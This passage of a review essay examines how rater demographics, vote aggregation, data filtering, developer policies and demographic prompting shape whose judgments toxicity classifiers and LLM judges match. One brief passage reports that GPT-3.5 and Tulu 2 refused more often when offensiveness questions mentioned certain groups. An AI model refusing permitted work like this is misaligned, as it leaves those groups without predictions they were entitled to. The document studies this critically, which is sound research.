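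Other teams have relied on small groups of annotators from similar backgrounds. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, had 16 people relabel three collections of prompts and chatbot responses. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had university staff and students label Reddit comments in six languages. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, studied the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab.

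| Dataset | Raters | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dynahate | 20 | All under 40; mostly women, White and British |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | Psychology undergraduates; mostly young and liberal |
| Kou and colleagues' three datasets | 16 | Men from one country, all with a university affiliation and some training in machine learning |
| ToxiREX | 17 | University staff and students, three per language |

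Kou and colleagues state that their task is objective and that this minimizes gender and regional bias, but they offer no measurement to support this. They could have tested it by having women, or people from another country, relabel a few hundred of the prompts.

ToxiREX's abstract says native speakers labeled the test comments, but the three people who labeled the English ones came from the Netherlands, Iran and Russia, and none listed English as a native language. A model that matches these labels doesn't necessarily match American or British readers. Nine of the 17 raters called themselves left-wing, socialist or liberal, while only two mentioned conservatism. This could skew the labels if beliefs shape toxicity ratings, as Sap and colleagues argue.

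Three men aged 18 to 24 rated the Turkish comments, and they agreed on toxicity more than the raters of any other language (kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.32 to 0.53). Three people are too few to show why. But if similar raters agree more easily, high agreement can be a sign of a narrow panel as well as of reliable labels.

Small panels are easier to manage. *Learning from the Worst* explains that it kept its panel small because hiring, training and protecting people who read hateful posts every day is difficult. But with a small panel, a few people's habits can influence thousands of labels.

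### Raters' own views and written rules

A team can ask raters for their own view of a post or ask them to apply a written rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. In their experiment, raters with detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more often than raters who gave their own views, while a short definition hardly increased agreement. Detailed rules therefore make labels depend less on raters' personal standards and more on whoever writes the rules.

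POPQUORN took the descriptive approach by asking people how offensive they found each comment. Dynahate was closer to the prescriptive approach. Its raters had half a day of training and daily meetings, and the guidelines became more detailed after each round. Two experts in online hate oversaw the work, and 981 of the 9,950 entries in the third round went to expert review. Dynahate's match with native English speakers could come from the guidelines and the experts as much as from the 20 raters. Comparing the raters' demographics with those of the volunteers can't separate their effects.

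Kou and colleagues' raters applied a list of 15 categories adapted from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy. The list includes hate and violence, but also political campaigning and unqualified legal advice, which few readers would call toxic. The dataset in effect defines toxicity by OpenAI's rules for using its product. Raters' backgrounds can still affect how they read a borderline prompt, but the raters did not choose the categories.

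Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared novices with trained raters. They gave 857 American adults a short definition of hate speech and asked them to label 56 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, seven about each of eight groups, including women, Muslims and communists. Participants also rated the intelligence of a typical member of each group from 1 to 8. Each additional point was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more over the whole scale. The researchers suggest that novices try harder to protect groups they consider competent.

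The corpus's original labels show the opposite pattern. The 18 original raters had studied a coding manual and passed a test of about 30 messages. By majority vote, they were less likely to label a post as hateful if it mentioned a group whose name is associated with competence in English text. The researchers measured this association by how similar each group's name is to words for competence in a computer model of word use in Wikipedia.

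Training may explain the reversal, since it emphasized the harm that hate speech does to marginalized groups. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions, because the trained raters were also younger and more liberal than the novices, and the researchers measured stereotypes differently in the two studies. Gab's users may also write more hateful posts about groups they regard as less competent. A better test would randomly assign similar people to the two kinds of instructions and check whether the gaps between demographic groups shrink.

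### What a majority vote removes

Once the ratings are in, combining them can erase a minority's view even if the raters are a perfect sample of the population. Suppose that a fifth of the population would call a certain post toxic with a probability of 0.9, and everyone else would do so with a probability of 0.3. The probability for a randomly chosen rater is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

With five raters, the post gets a toxic label if at least three of them call it toxic. If each rater does so with probability p, the chance of a toxic label is

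10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Where the five raters come from | p | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 0.42 | 35% |
| Only the smaller group | 0.90 | 99% |
| Only the larger group | 0.30 | 16% |
| A pool with equal numbers from both groups | 0.60 | 68% |

Hiring more raters at random makes a toxic label less likely. With 101 raters, the chance falls to about 5%, because fewer than half of the population objects, and a larger vote reflects that more reliably. A toxic label would become more likely than not only if the smaller group made up more than a third of the raters.

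Keeping the share of raters who object preserves more information, but a score of 0.42 could mean either that most of one group objects or that everyone is equally unsure. And if a platform removes only posts that score above 0.5, the smaller group is outvoted at that step instead.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of combining ratings affect training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' own responses became.

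Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, using one person's rating by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

The amount of training data explains only part of the pattern. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so requiring unanimity leaves little training data. Majority voting may also have discarded some responses, because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it produces only one label per response.

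The experiment shows that how ratings are combined affects what a model learns. It doesn't show that majority voting moves the model toward any demographic group, because it measured the toxicity of the responses, not their agreement with particular people.

### The text that models learn from

Language models learn about words mostly from huge collections of web pages, which developers usually filter first. Santy and colleagues count word lists and toxicity filters among the design choices that can marginalize minority voices. One of the papers they cite, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021), examines one such collection, C4. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and other "bad" words. This removed 42% of the pages that were most likely in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only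 6% of those in White-aligned English.

A model trained on the remaining pages is exposed to fewer examples of how Black and Latino writers use words that outsiders consider offensive. It could therefore misjudge those words, but this is an inference, because the study measured which pages were removed and did not test how their removal affected toxicity judgments.

Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models on differently filtered text and found that removing toxic pages made the models worse at recognizing toxicity. Their filter used Perspective API's scores, so what Perspective rated as toxic influenced which text the models were trained on. But they didn't test whether the filter made the models' verdicts worse for some groups of readers than for others.

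Stereotypes in the text that remains may also affect a classifier. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on random parts of the Gab Hate Corpus, 100 times each, and recorded how often each kind flagged harmless posts. All three did so more often when a post mentioned a group that English text portrays as cold or incompetent. The classifiers based on Google's language model BERT flagged every harmless post that contained "bisexual", but rarely flagged harmless posts that contained "Buddhist".

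The pattern can arise from the labeled posts alone, without BERT's pretraining text. One of the other classifiers only counted words in the labeled Gab posts, and it made the same kind of error as BERT. If most Gab posts that mention a group are hateful, for example, a classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. Pretraining may add to the effect, since the association with competence was stronger for BERT (a coefficient of −0.23) than for the word-counting classifier (−0.09). But the two classifiers differ in too many other ways to establish this.

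These errors affect people who write about the groups in question, so they differ from gaps in group alignment. A classifier can flag too many harmless posts about bisexual people while matching bisexual and straight raters equally badly. To connect the two problems, a study would need members of the groups mentioned in the posts to rate those same posts.

### The people and policies behind chat models

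After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and to prefer some responses to others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a survey about their backgrounds. Of those 19, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

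These raters were young and educated, and most weren't Western, but the model didn't necessarily learn Filipino or Bangladeshi standards. OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, so someone in Manila had a better chance of getting the job if their judgments resembled those of the researchers in California. Raters' nationality can therefore be a poor guide to the standard a model learns from them.

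Companies tend to publish less about the raters of newer models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, says that crowd workers compared responses and tested the models' safety, but doesn't give their ages, countries or education. Without such details, outsiders can't check whether a model's raters resemble the groups whose judgments it matches.

Developers have also replaced some human ratings with written policies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and compares responses according to a list of principles, which replaces much of the human feedback about harmful content. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement between people and may impose a narrow set of values. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has a similar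 document called the Model Spec.

These documents make a developer's standards easier to inspect than the preferences of anonymous raters. They also give the people who write them more influence over what counts as harmful, much as detailed guidelines do in a dataset. But readers can't tell from a published policy how a model will judge an ambiguous joke, so they can't tell from the policy alone which group's toxicity ratings the model will match.

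### Training the same model on different people's ratings

The most direct way to test whether raters' backgrounds affect a model is to train copies of it on different groups' ratings. Ali and colleagues did this to compare women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They didn't train separate models on American and German ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a country's standards carry over to the model.

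Men rated the chatbot responses 18% less toxic than comparable women did. The 18% probably refers to the odds of giving a higher rating, not to points on the scale. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black people rated them as more emotionally aware than White people did.

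The models reproduced these differences. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. In each pair, the better score went to the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly. This suggests that the models learned how strict each group was, which could happen even if the groups agreed on what makes a response toxic or caring.

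The next table compares the effect of gender with the effects of three technical choices from the same study.

| Choice | Additional reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| One training algorithm (DPO) instead of another (GRPO) | 0.139 |

The last row comes from models that were also trained on ratings of emotional awareness, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, choices that look purely technical changed the models more than the raters' gender did, so balancing the raters by gender would leave these larger effects in place.

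The scoring method is a more serious problem for the racial comparison. GPT-4o mini scored the models' responses, and Alipour and colleagues found that its offensiveness ratings correlate better with White raters' than with Black raters'. If its emotional awareness scores are also closer to White raters' judgments, they would favor models trained on White people's ratings. Human experts agreed with 85% of its scores, but this doesn't rule out a bias if the experts shared it. Having people from each group score the responses would show whether a model trained on a group's ratings pleases that group.

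The experiment also measured what the models wrote, not how they rated people's posts. A model that learns to write more politely doesn't necessarily rate more strictly. So the study is good evidence that feedback from different people produces different behavior, but only indirect evidence of what causes the gaps in toxicity verdicts.

### Comparing base and instruct models

Occhipinti and colleagues came closer to testing when the skew enters language model judges by running 11 models in both base and instruct versions. The White–Black gap was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models. Taken at face value, these gaps mean that the skew was there before any human feedback and that later training roughly halved it.

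The uneven number of raters is again a problem, because it affects the base and instruct models differently. A larger group of raters gives an advantage only to a model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers. On a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread), the base models averaged 0.92 and the instruct models 0.27.

The table adds a confident model to the earlier example of a group split evenly across the five-point scale. It gives the average score, where 1 means identical distributions.

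| Model's prediction | Hundreds of raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each answer | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 100% on the middle answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a model puts all its probability on one answer, its score depends only on the average number of steps between that answer and the raters' answers. On average, this distance is the same for one randomly chosen rater as for a large group, so the model doesn't appear to favor the larger group.

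This effect alone could make base models look closest to White raters, by far the largest racial group. It may also partly explain why base models were closest to the oldest raters. The oldest bracket covers ten years and most of the younger ones cover five, so it may have had more raters per text. However, this wouldn't explain why most instruct models were closest to the youngest raters.

When Occhipinti and colleagues compared only each model's most likely answer with each group's most common one, the racial gaps largely closed for the base models but remained for the instruct models. This comparison could hide a real preference when a model's five answers are almost equally likely, because small accidental differences then decide which one ranks first. The result therefore may not mean that the skew arises mainly in later training, and the original figures suggest the opposite.

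I don't think the comparison can show whether the skew predates human feedback, because the evidence that base models lean toward White raters is too weak. Even if the versions clearly differed, we couldn't attribute the difference to human raters alone, since later training can also include written policies and examples generated by other models. Developers could learn more by saving a copy of a model after each training stage and testing all the copies on posts with equal numbers of ratings from each group.

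### Labels made by other models

Human ratings can also influence a classifier indirectly, through another model's labels. To save money, Kou and colleagues had raters give each of the 88,762 training texts only its most obvious category, and label only the much smaller validation and test sets in full. An algorithm then added the missing categories to the training texts.

The algorithm assigns each category to the same share of training texts as the raters did in the validation set. The largest of the three datasets has 2,000 validation prompts and 48,768 training prompts. If the raters find hateful or violent content in 100 of the validation prompts, or 5%, the algorithm assigns that category to 2,438 training prompts. If stricter raters found it in 150, the algorithm would assign it to 3,657. Each additional validation prompt that the raters put in the category therefore leads the algorithm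 to label about 24 more training prompts.

Kou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, adding the missing categories in this way leads to fewer errors than treating them as absent. But the proof takes the true labels as given, and in the experiments these labels come from the panel's majority vote. A classifier with fewer errors therefore matches the 16 men's judgments more closely, and may or may not match anyone else's more closely.

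Schouten and colleagues relied on another model more heavily, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to label about 125,000 training comments for ToxiREX, nearly three quarters of them in English. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels, and it kept much of GPT-4o's performance at a far lower cost. The smaller model probably also inherited some of GPT-4o's leanings, such as the greater distance from Black raters that Schäfer and colleagues found. ToxiREX's test set has only three raters per language, too few to confirm this.

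The researchers also used GPT-4o to select conversations for the dataset, prompting it to look for hate speech and keeping the roughly 10% that it flagged. They reasoned that language models tend to flag too much, so this would preserve most of the toxic comments. The human raters of the test set then saw only conversations from that 10%. Their labels can reveal comments that GPT-4o wrongly labeled toxic, but not toxic conversations that it failed to flag. If it tends to miss insults that only some communities recognize, those insults will be missing from both the training data and the test, and the smaller model will score well without detecting them. Having people from several communities label a random sample of the rejected conversations would show how much GPT-4o missed.

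## Whose judgments a toxicity system should follow, and whether models can be steered to them

A gap between a model's ratings and those of a group of raters is a fault only if the model is supposed to match that group. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings are about 0.2 points further from Black raters' answers than from White raters'. That may be acceptable in a model meant to predict the average American's reaction, because its ratings will be further from those of any group that differs from the average. But the same gap is a defect in a model meant to protect the people whom abusive posts are about. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps without specifying what outcome would be fair. They treat the decision to pool everyone's ratings as a moral choice as well as a technical one.

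### Four possible answers

A system could follow the public as a whole, so that everyone's view counts equally and nobody has to decide which groups deserve extra weight. Removing a post also restricts its writer, so it seems fair to require that most readers object, not only the most easily offended. The main objection is that a minority loses whenever it disagrees with the majority. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, compare this with the tyranny of the majority in politics, which governments usually limit with safeguards such as a second legislative chamber. Raters also aren't a cross-section of the public. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that most crowd workers are young, so a majority vote hides the different views that older adults can have about aging.

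Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for listening to the people a post targets, because the post would harm them most and they probably have the most relevant experience of that harm. But someone has to decide whom a post targets, the targeted group may be divided, and a post that merely swears has no target. Fleisig and colleagues want to identify posts on which the group's members disagree with the majority, so that whoever decides about those posts can take the disagreement into account, but they don't give the group a veto. Following the group doesn't always mean removing more posts, since outsiders in the ModelCitizens data objected to some kinds of post more than the targeted groups did.

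A third possibility is to follow the users of the particular service, since a chat for gamers and a support group for grieving parents need different standards. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the judgments a model has learned may not suit every service, or even every post on one service. They also cite evidence that people can see moderation decisions as more legitimate when juries of platform members make them. But current users don't include the people who have already left. If abuse has driven most women off a forum, a model that follows the remaining users will let the abuse through and keep women away. Following users therefore works better for swearing and rudeness than for hate.

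The last option is to have raters apply a written rule. Writers can read it in advance, critics can argue with its wording, and it can protect a minority that would be outvoted. Röttger and colleagues also found that raters agree more when they have detailed guidelines. But whoever writes the rule decides whose standards count, and raters still have to interpret words such as "demeaning". Gordon and colleagues expect clearer instructions to settle only some of the disagreement about what counts as harassment. Under a written rule, a gap between Black and White raters means that the rule is vague or that some raters are misapplying it, and neither group's average is automatically right.

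### A reclaimed slur

Suppose a Black man writes a post in African American English (AAE) congratulating a friend, whom he addresses with the reclaimed form of an anti-Black slur. Suppose 20% of Black readers and 60% of other readers would call the post toxic. These figures are invented to illustrate how the four answers differ.

If 13% of the public is Black, the share of all readers who call the post toxic is

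0.13 × 0.20 + 0.87 × 0.60 = 0.55

A majority vote of the public would therefore remove a friendly message. The verdict could also depend on what raters know about the writer. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less likely to find AAE text offensive if they knew it was in AAE or that its author was probably Black.

Black raters would keep the post, because only 20% of them object. But the post doesn't attack Black people, so a system that consults the targeted group would ask them only if it mistook the greeting for an attack or consulted them whenever the slur appeared. If a White stranger sent the same words during an argument, many Black readers would probably judge them differently. A classifier that sees only the text has to give both posts the same score.

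If the system follows a service's users, the result depends on the share of them who are Black, b. The share who object is 0.60 − 0.40b, which falls below half once b exceeds 25%. The post would stay up on a forum where 40% of users are Black but not on one where 10% are, so Black users would have the least freedom to talk this way on the services where they are most outnumbered.

A written rule that bans slurs removes the post, but one that bans attacking people because of their race permits it. If the rule lets people reclaim slurs aimed at their own group, raters have to guess the writer's race, and some guesses will be wrong. The best solution for this post is probably to ban attacks and have Black raters judge whether the post is one. The platform would still have to predict their judgments, because it can't ask them about every post.

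### Telling a model whose view to take

The easiest way to get such a prediction is demographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues added a profile with one or two traits, such as "woman" or "Black woman", to the prompt and checked whether the model's answers moved closer to that group's ratings. They tested all four traits (gender, age, race and education) individually and in all six pairs.

For the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer as a man raised its match with the four men's answers from 0.76 to 0.91, on the scale where 1 means identical distributions. Telling it to answer as a woman raised its match with the four women's answers only from 0.64 to 0.67. With that profile, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Two of the women chose that answer, but another chose "very offensive", to which the model gave almost no probability.

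Across the three tasks, profiles improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruct models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling instruct models to judge as a Black rater lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, and telling them to judge as a Black woman lowered their match with Black women by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. The profiles for women and for Asian raters each lowered the match by 0.035.

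The loss of 0.074 with the profile is equivalent to about 30 extra one-step changes per 100 ratings. It is also about three times the gap the profile might have closed, which was the default gap of 0.023 between White and Black raters on offensiveness. Both scores use the same people's ratings, so unequal group sizes can't easily explain the loss, but the result still depends on POPQUORN's small number of Black raters.

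The next table shows how much each group's average offensiveness rating differs from the overall average, and how much the profile changed the models' ratings. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one step.

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in instruct models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
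| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

The Black profile raised the instruct models' ratings by 0.080, although Black raters were only 0.052 above the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group as easily offended. The results for women support this better than those for Black raters, because women rated almost exactly like everyone else and the female profile still raised the models' ratings. General caution about any mention of identity wouldn't explain the pattern, since the White and male profiles lowered the ratings.

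The overshoot alone can't account for the loss of 0.074. The profile would move a model that started at the overall average from 0.052 too low for Black raters to 0.028 too high, which is an improvement. The more likely cause is that instruct models already overrated how offensive many comments were. Across all models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in a model's ratings and the change in its match was −0.93. Base models also started too high, but most profiles lowered their ratings, so their match improved.

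On politeness, profiles also seemed to help by accident. The models rated the emails as less polite than people did (0.38 on average, against 0.58), and most profiles raised the models' ratings. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Larger models were no easier to steer, with almost no correlation between size and improvement.

### House numbers and star signs

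A change in a model's answers doesn't show that the model used the profile's content, because almost any extra text can change them. Schäfer and colleagues therefore also used placebo prompts, which described the rater by height, star sign, house number, favorite color and something the rater enjoys. They chose these details at random and measured how far the ratings moved from those given without such a description.

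The placebos moved offensiveness ratings more than the demographic profiles did. With a placebo, GPT-4o's ratings shifted by about 0.24 points and Claude's by about 0.21, compared with 0.19 and 0.16 with a profile. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic prompting has a more systematic effect, because the size of the shift varied with traits such as gender and age but stayed stable across the placebo details.

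Their own figures for offensiveness make this hard to accept. GPT-4o's ratings shifted by 0.29 when the description included the star sign Cancer and by 0.21 when it included Gemini. That gap of 0.08 is twice the gap between the Black and White profiles (0.22 and 0.18). The case is better for politeness, where Claude's shift grew from 0.16 for the youngest profiles to 0.26 for the oldest, a clearer trend than any placebo produced. But the experiment measured only how far the ratings moved, so it can't show whether a profile brought the model's ratings closer to those of real people of that age.

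### One trait or eight

Sun and colleagues asked models how offensive "a White person" or "a Black person", for example, would find a text, and compared the answers with real ratings. The results depended on the model and the task. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2, also refused more often when a question about offensiveness mentioned certain groups, such as Black people. A platform that relied on such a model would lack some predictions for the groups it was trying to include.

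Giving a model more of a person's traits does not necessarily bring it closer to that person's toxicity judgments. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of eight traits that raters had reported, including religion, politics and whether they were LGBTQ+. Four of the five small models did best with one to three traits, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1 7B, did best with none. Mistral 7B gained the most, with its weighted kappa rising from 0.276 with no traits to 0.323 with LGBTQ+ status and political affiliation.

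Eight traits can form 255 combinations, so the best one will look good partly by luck, and the gain needs confirming on new ratings. Luck alone wouldn't produce a peak at one to three traits, however. It would most often produce one at four, because there are more combinations of four traits (70) than of any other number.

On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, profiles rarely helped, and race was the only trait that did. Qwen did best with race alone, and race was part of every top combination for Mistral. This result and the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found can both be true, because kappa pools all the raters, about three quarters of whom are White. If a White profile helps and a Black profile hurts, the pooled score can still rise. A platform that wants to follow Black users' judgments should therefore measure agreement with Black raters separately.

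### Asking for a percentage

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, got better results by asking a model what percentage of women would rate a comment as toxic, instead of telling it to be a woman. They compared its estimates with people's own ratings of 120 comments, each rated by about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The models also estimated the percentage more accurately than people did, even people who belonged to the group in question.

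A few raters are a low bar. If a share p of a group finds a comment toxic, and n randomly chosen members answer yes or no, the expected squared error of their average is

p(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.7 and n = 4, this is 0.0525, which corresponds to a typical error of 23 percentage points. A model can therefore be off by 23 points on such a comment and still do as well as four raters. With 20 raters, the typical error falls to about 10 points. The model is useful if the alternative is a handful of raters, but it doesn't replace a proper sample.

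A model can also estimate each group's judgments accurately without accurately predicting how the groups differ. To check this, Amin and colleagues subtracted each estimate for one group from the estimate for another and correlated the result with the real difference. For women and men, the best models had correlations of 0.31 to 0.34, about the same as people. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for people guessing about their own group but only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning. Only about 15 non-binary raters judged each comment, so noise probably lowered all of these figures, but it affected people and models alike.

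On DICES-350, the models' errors were generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as White raters. Errors also grew for all 16 models as the target narrowed from college graduates to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But narrower groups weren't always harder, as several models did worse on Generation Z as a whole than on Generation Z men with a high school education or less.

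Longer reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" didn't target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model applies a rule about what toxicity is instead of predicting people's reactions. This might be useful to a platform that wants a model to apply a written rule, but it is a fault in a model meant to predict a group's opinion. The example also shows that people can object strongly to a post that isn't about them.

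Amin and colleagues' results and those of Occhipinti and colleagues suggest opposite conclusions, but the two studies don't directly test each other's findings. Amin and colleagues asked models for a single percentage, while Occhipinti and colleagues needed them to reproduce a group's full distribution of answers, often from just one or two raters per text. The studies also covered different groups, since Amin and colleagues' 120 comments have no separate ratings by race. Asking models what percentage of Black raters would find each POPQUORN comment offensive would show whether the wording of the question explains the conflicting results.

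The studies agree more that part of the problem comes from instruction training. Amin and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 12B was off by 0.9 percentage points on average and the instruct version by 9.8, although the base version's answers varied far more. This fits Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that the losses from profiles appear mainly after instruction training.

### Predicting people from their own ratings

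Other methods learn from individual raters' labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, one part of the model processes the text, and a separate output for each rater predicts that person's label. The model then takes a majority vote of the predicted labels. This did as well as or better than training on majority-vote labels in seven classification tasks, and the spread of the predictions indicates how much people are likely to disagree. The method follows the majority by default, but a platform could instead count only the predicted votes of the raters it wants to follow.

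Jury learning lets the operator choose whose judgments the system follows by setting the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system draws raters with those traits from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median of the averages. The jury can also vary with the topic, for instance by adding religious jurors for a comment about religion. The system can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict.

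Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system predicts how each juror would rate a comment, and its average error was 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

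The 14% shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The moderators chose the juries, and nobody asked the communities' members whether they preferred the results. Giving a rare group more seats also doesn't add people to the dataset, so if it has only a few non-binary raters, the system will repeatedly use predictions of those same few people's judgments.

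Fleisig and colleagues automate the choice of jury. One model identifies the group a post might harm. A second predicts each rater's score from the text, the rater's demographics and their answers to a short survey about their online life, including whether they have been a target of toxic content. The system then reports the predicted scores of the raters who belong to the identified group. Its error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored individual raters.

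The table shows the average error for individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Information in addition to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Rater's ID number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey helped as much as the demographics, so a platform may not have to ask raters about sensitive traits such as sexual orientation. It would still need to know whether at least some raters belong to the targeted group.

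These figures conflict with those of Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that ID numbers helped much more than demographics. The way a model uses the ID may explain part of the conflict. Gordon and colleagues used the same toxicity data as Fleisig and colleagues and found that IDs improved their system substantially. Their system borrows from movie recommendation software, which learns individual tastes. Fleisig and colleagues just put the ID number in front of the text, and they suspect that their language model couldn't make good use of it.

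Their demographic result may also be less different than it looks. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so a full description usually identified a single rater. As in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, the description may have served mainly to identify the rater, which would not help with new raters.

That limitation matters less when a platform wants to follow a group's judgments than when it wants to predict a stranger's. If a model has learned how 200 Black raters tend to rate posts, the platform can average their predicted ratings of a new post without predicting anyone else's. The average will represent those 200 people, and it will be only as good as the method used to recruit them.

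### Newer methods and more raters

Recent methods try to share information between similar raters without assuming that everyone in a group agrees. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts raters into clusters by how often they agree and learns from each cluster. It reports better results than both a majority vote and a separate model for each rater. Clustering avoids the assumption that people of one race think alike, but a platform would still have to decide which cluster to follow. That choice would be harder to defend in public than following the people a post is about, because a cluster is defined only by its members' agreement with one another.

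Xu and Jurgens describe several other methods. NUTMEG (2025) estimates a separate correct label for each demographic group and how reliable each rater is, so that a careless rater's labels aren't mistaken for a group's distinct view. DEM-MoE (2026) has specialized components for different demographic patterns and is meant to capture combinations such as race and gender. Another 2025 method generates a small set of model adjustments for each rater, which makes it practical to cover many more people. Xu and Jurgens find that methods that share some information between raters generally work best, but warn that the evidence is mixed on whether adding demographics helps.

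The most direct way to measure a group's judgments is to recruit more of its members, have them rate the same posts as everyone else, and keep their ratings separate. Averaging those ratings requires no theory of how the group thinks. Occhipinti and colleagues recommend against substituting demographic prompts for recruitment, and Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, even when a model's estimate would be more accurate.

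Recruiting people to test a model can be cheap. Amin and colleagues paid non-binary participants $1.40 to rate 24 comments. At that rate, roughly 1,800 ratings (about 15 for each of 120 comments) cost a little over $100 before the recruitment site's fees. Finding participants was harder than paying them, and it gets harder for narrower groups. No platform could have people rate millions of posts a day this way, but a few thousand human ratings would be enough to check whether a prompt or a simulated jury moves a model toward the group's judgments or away from them.
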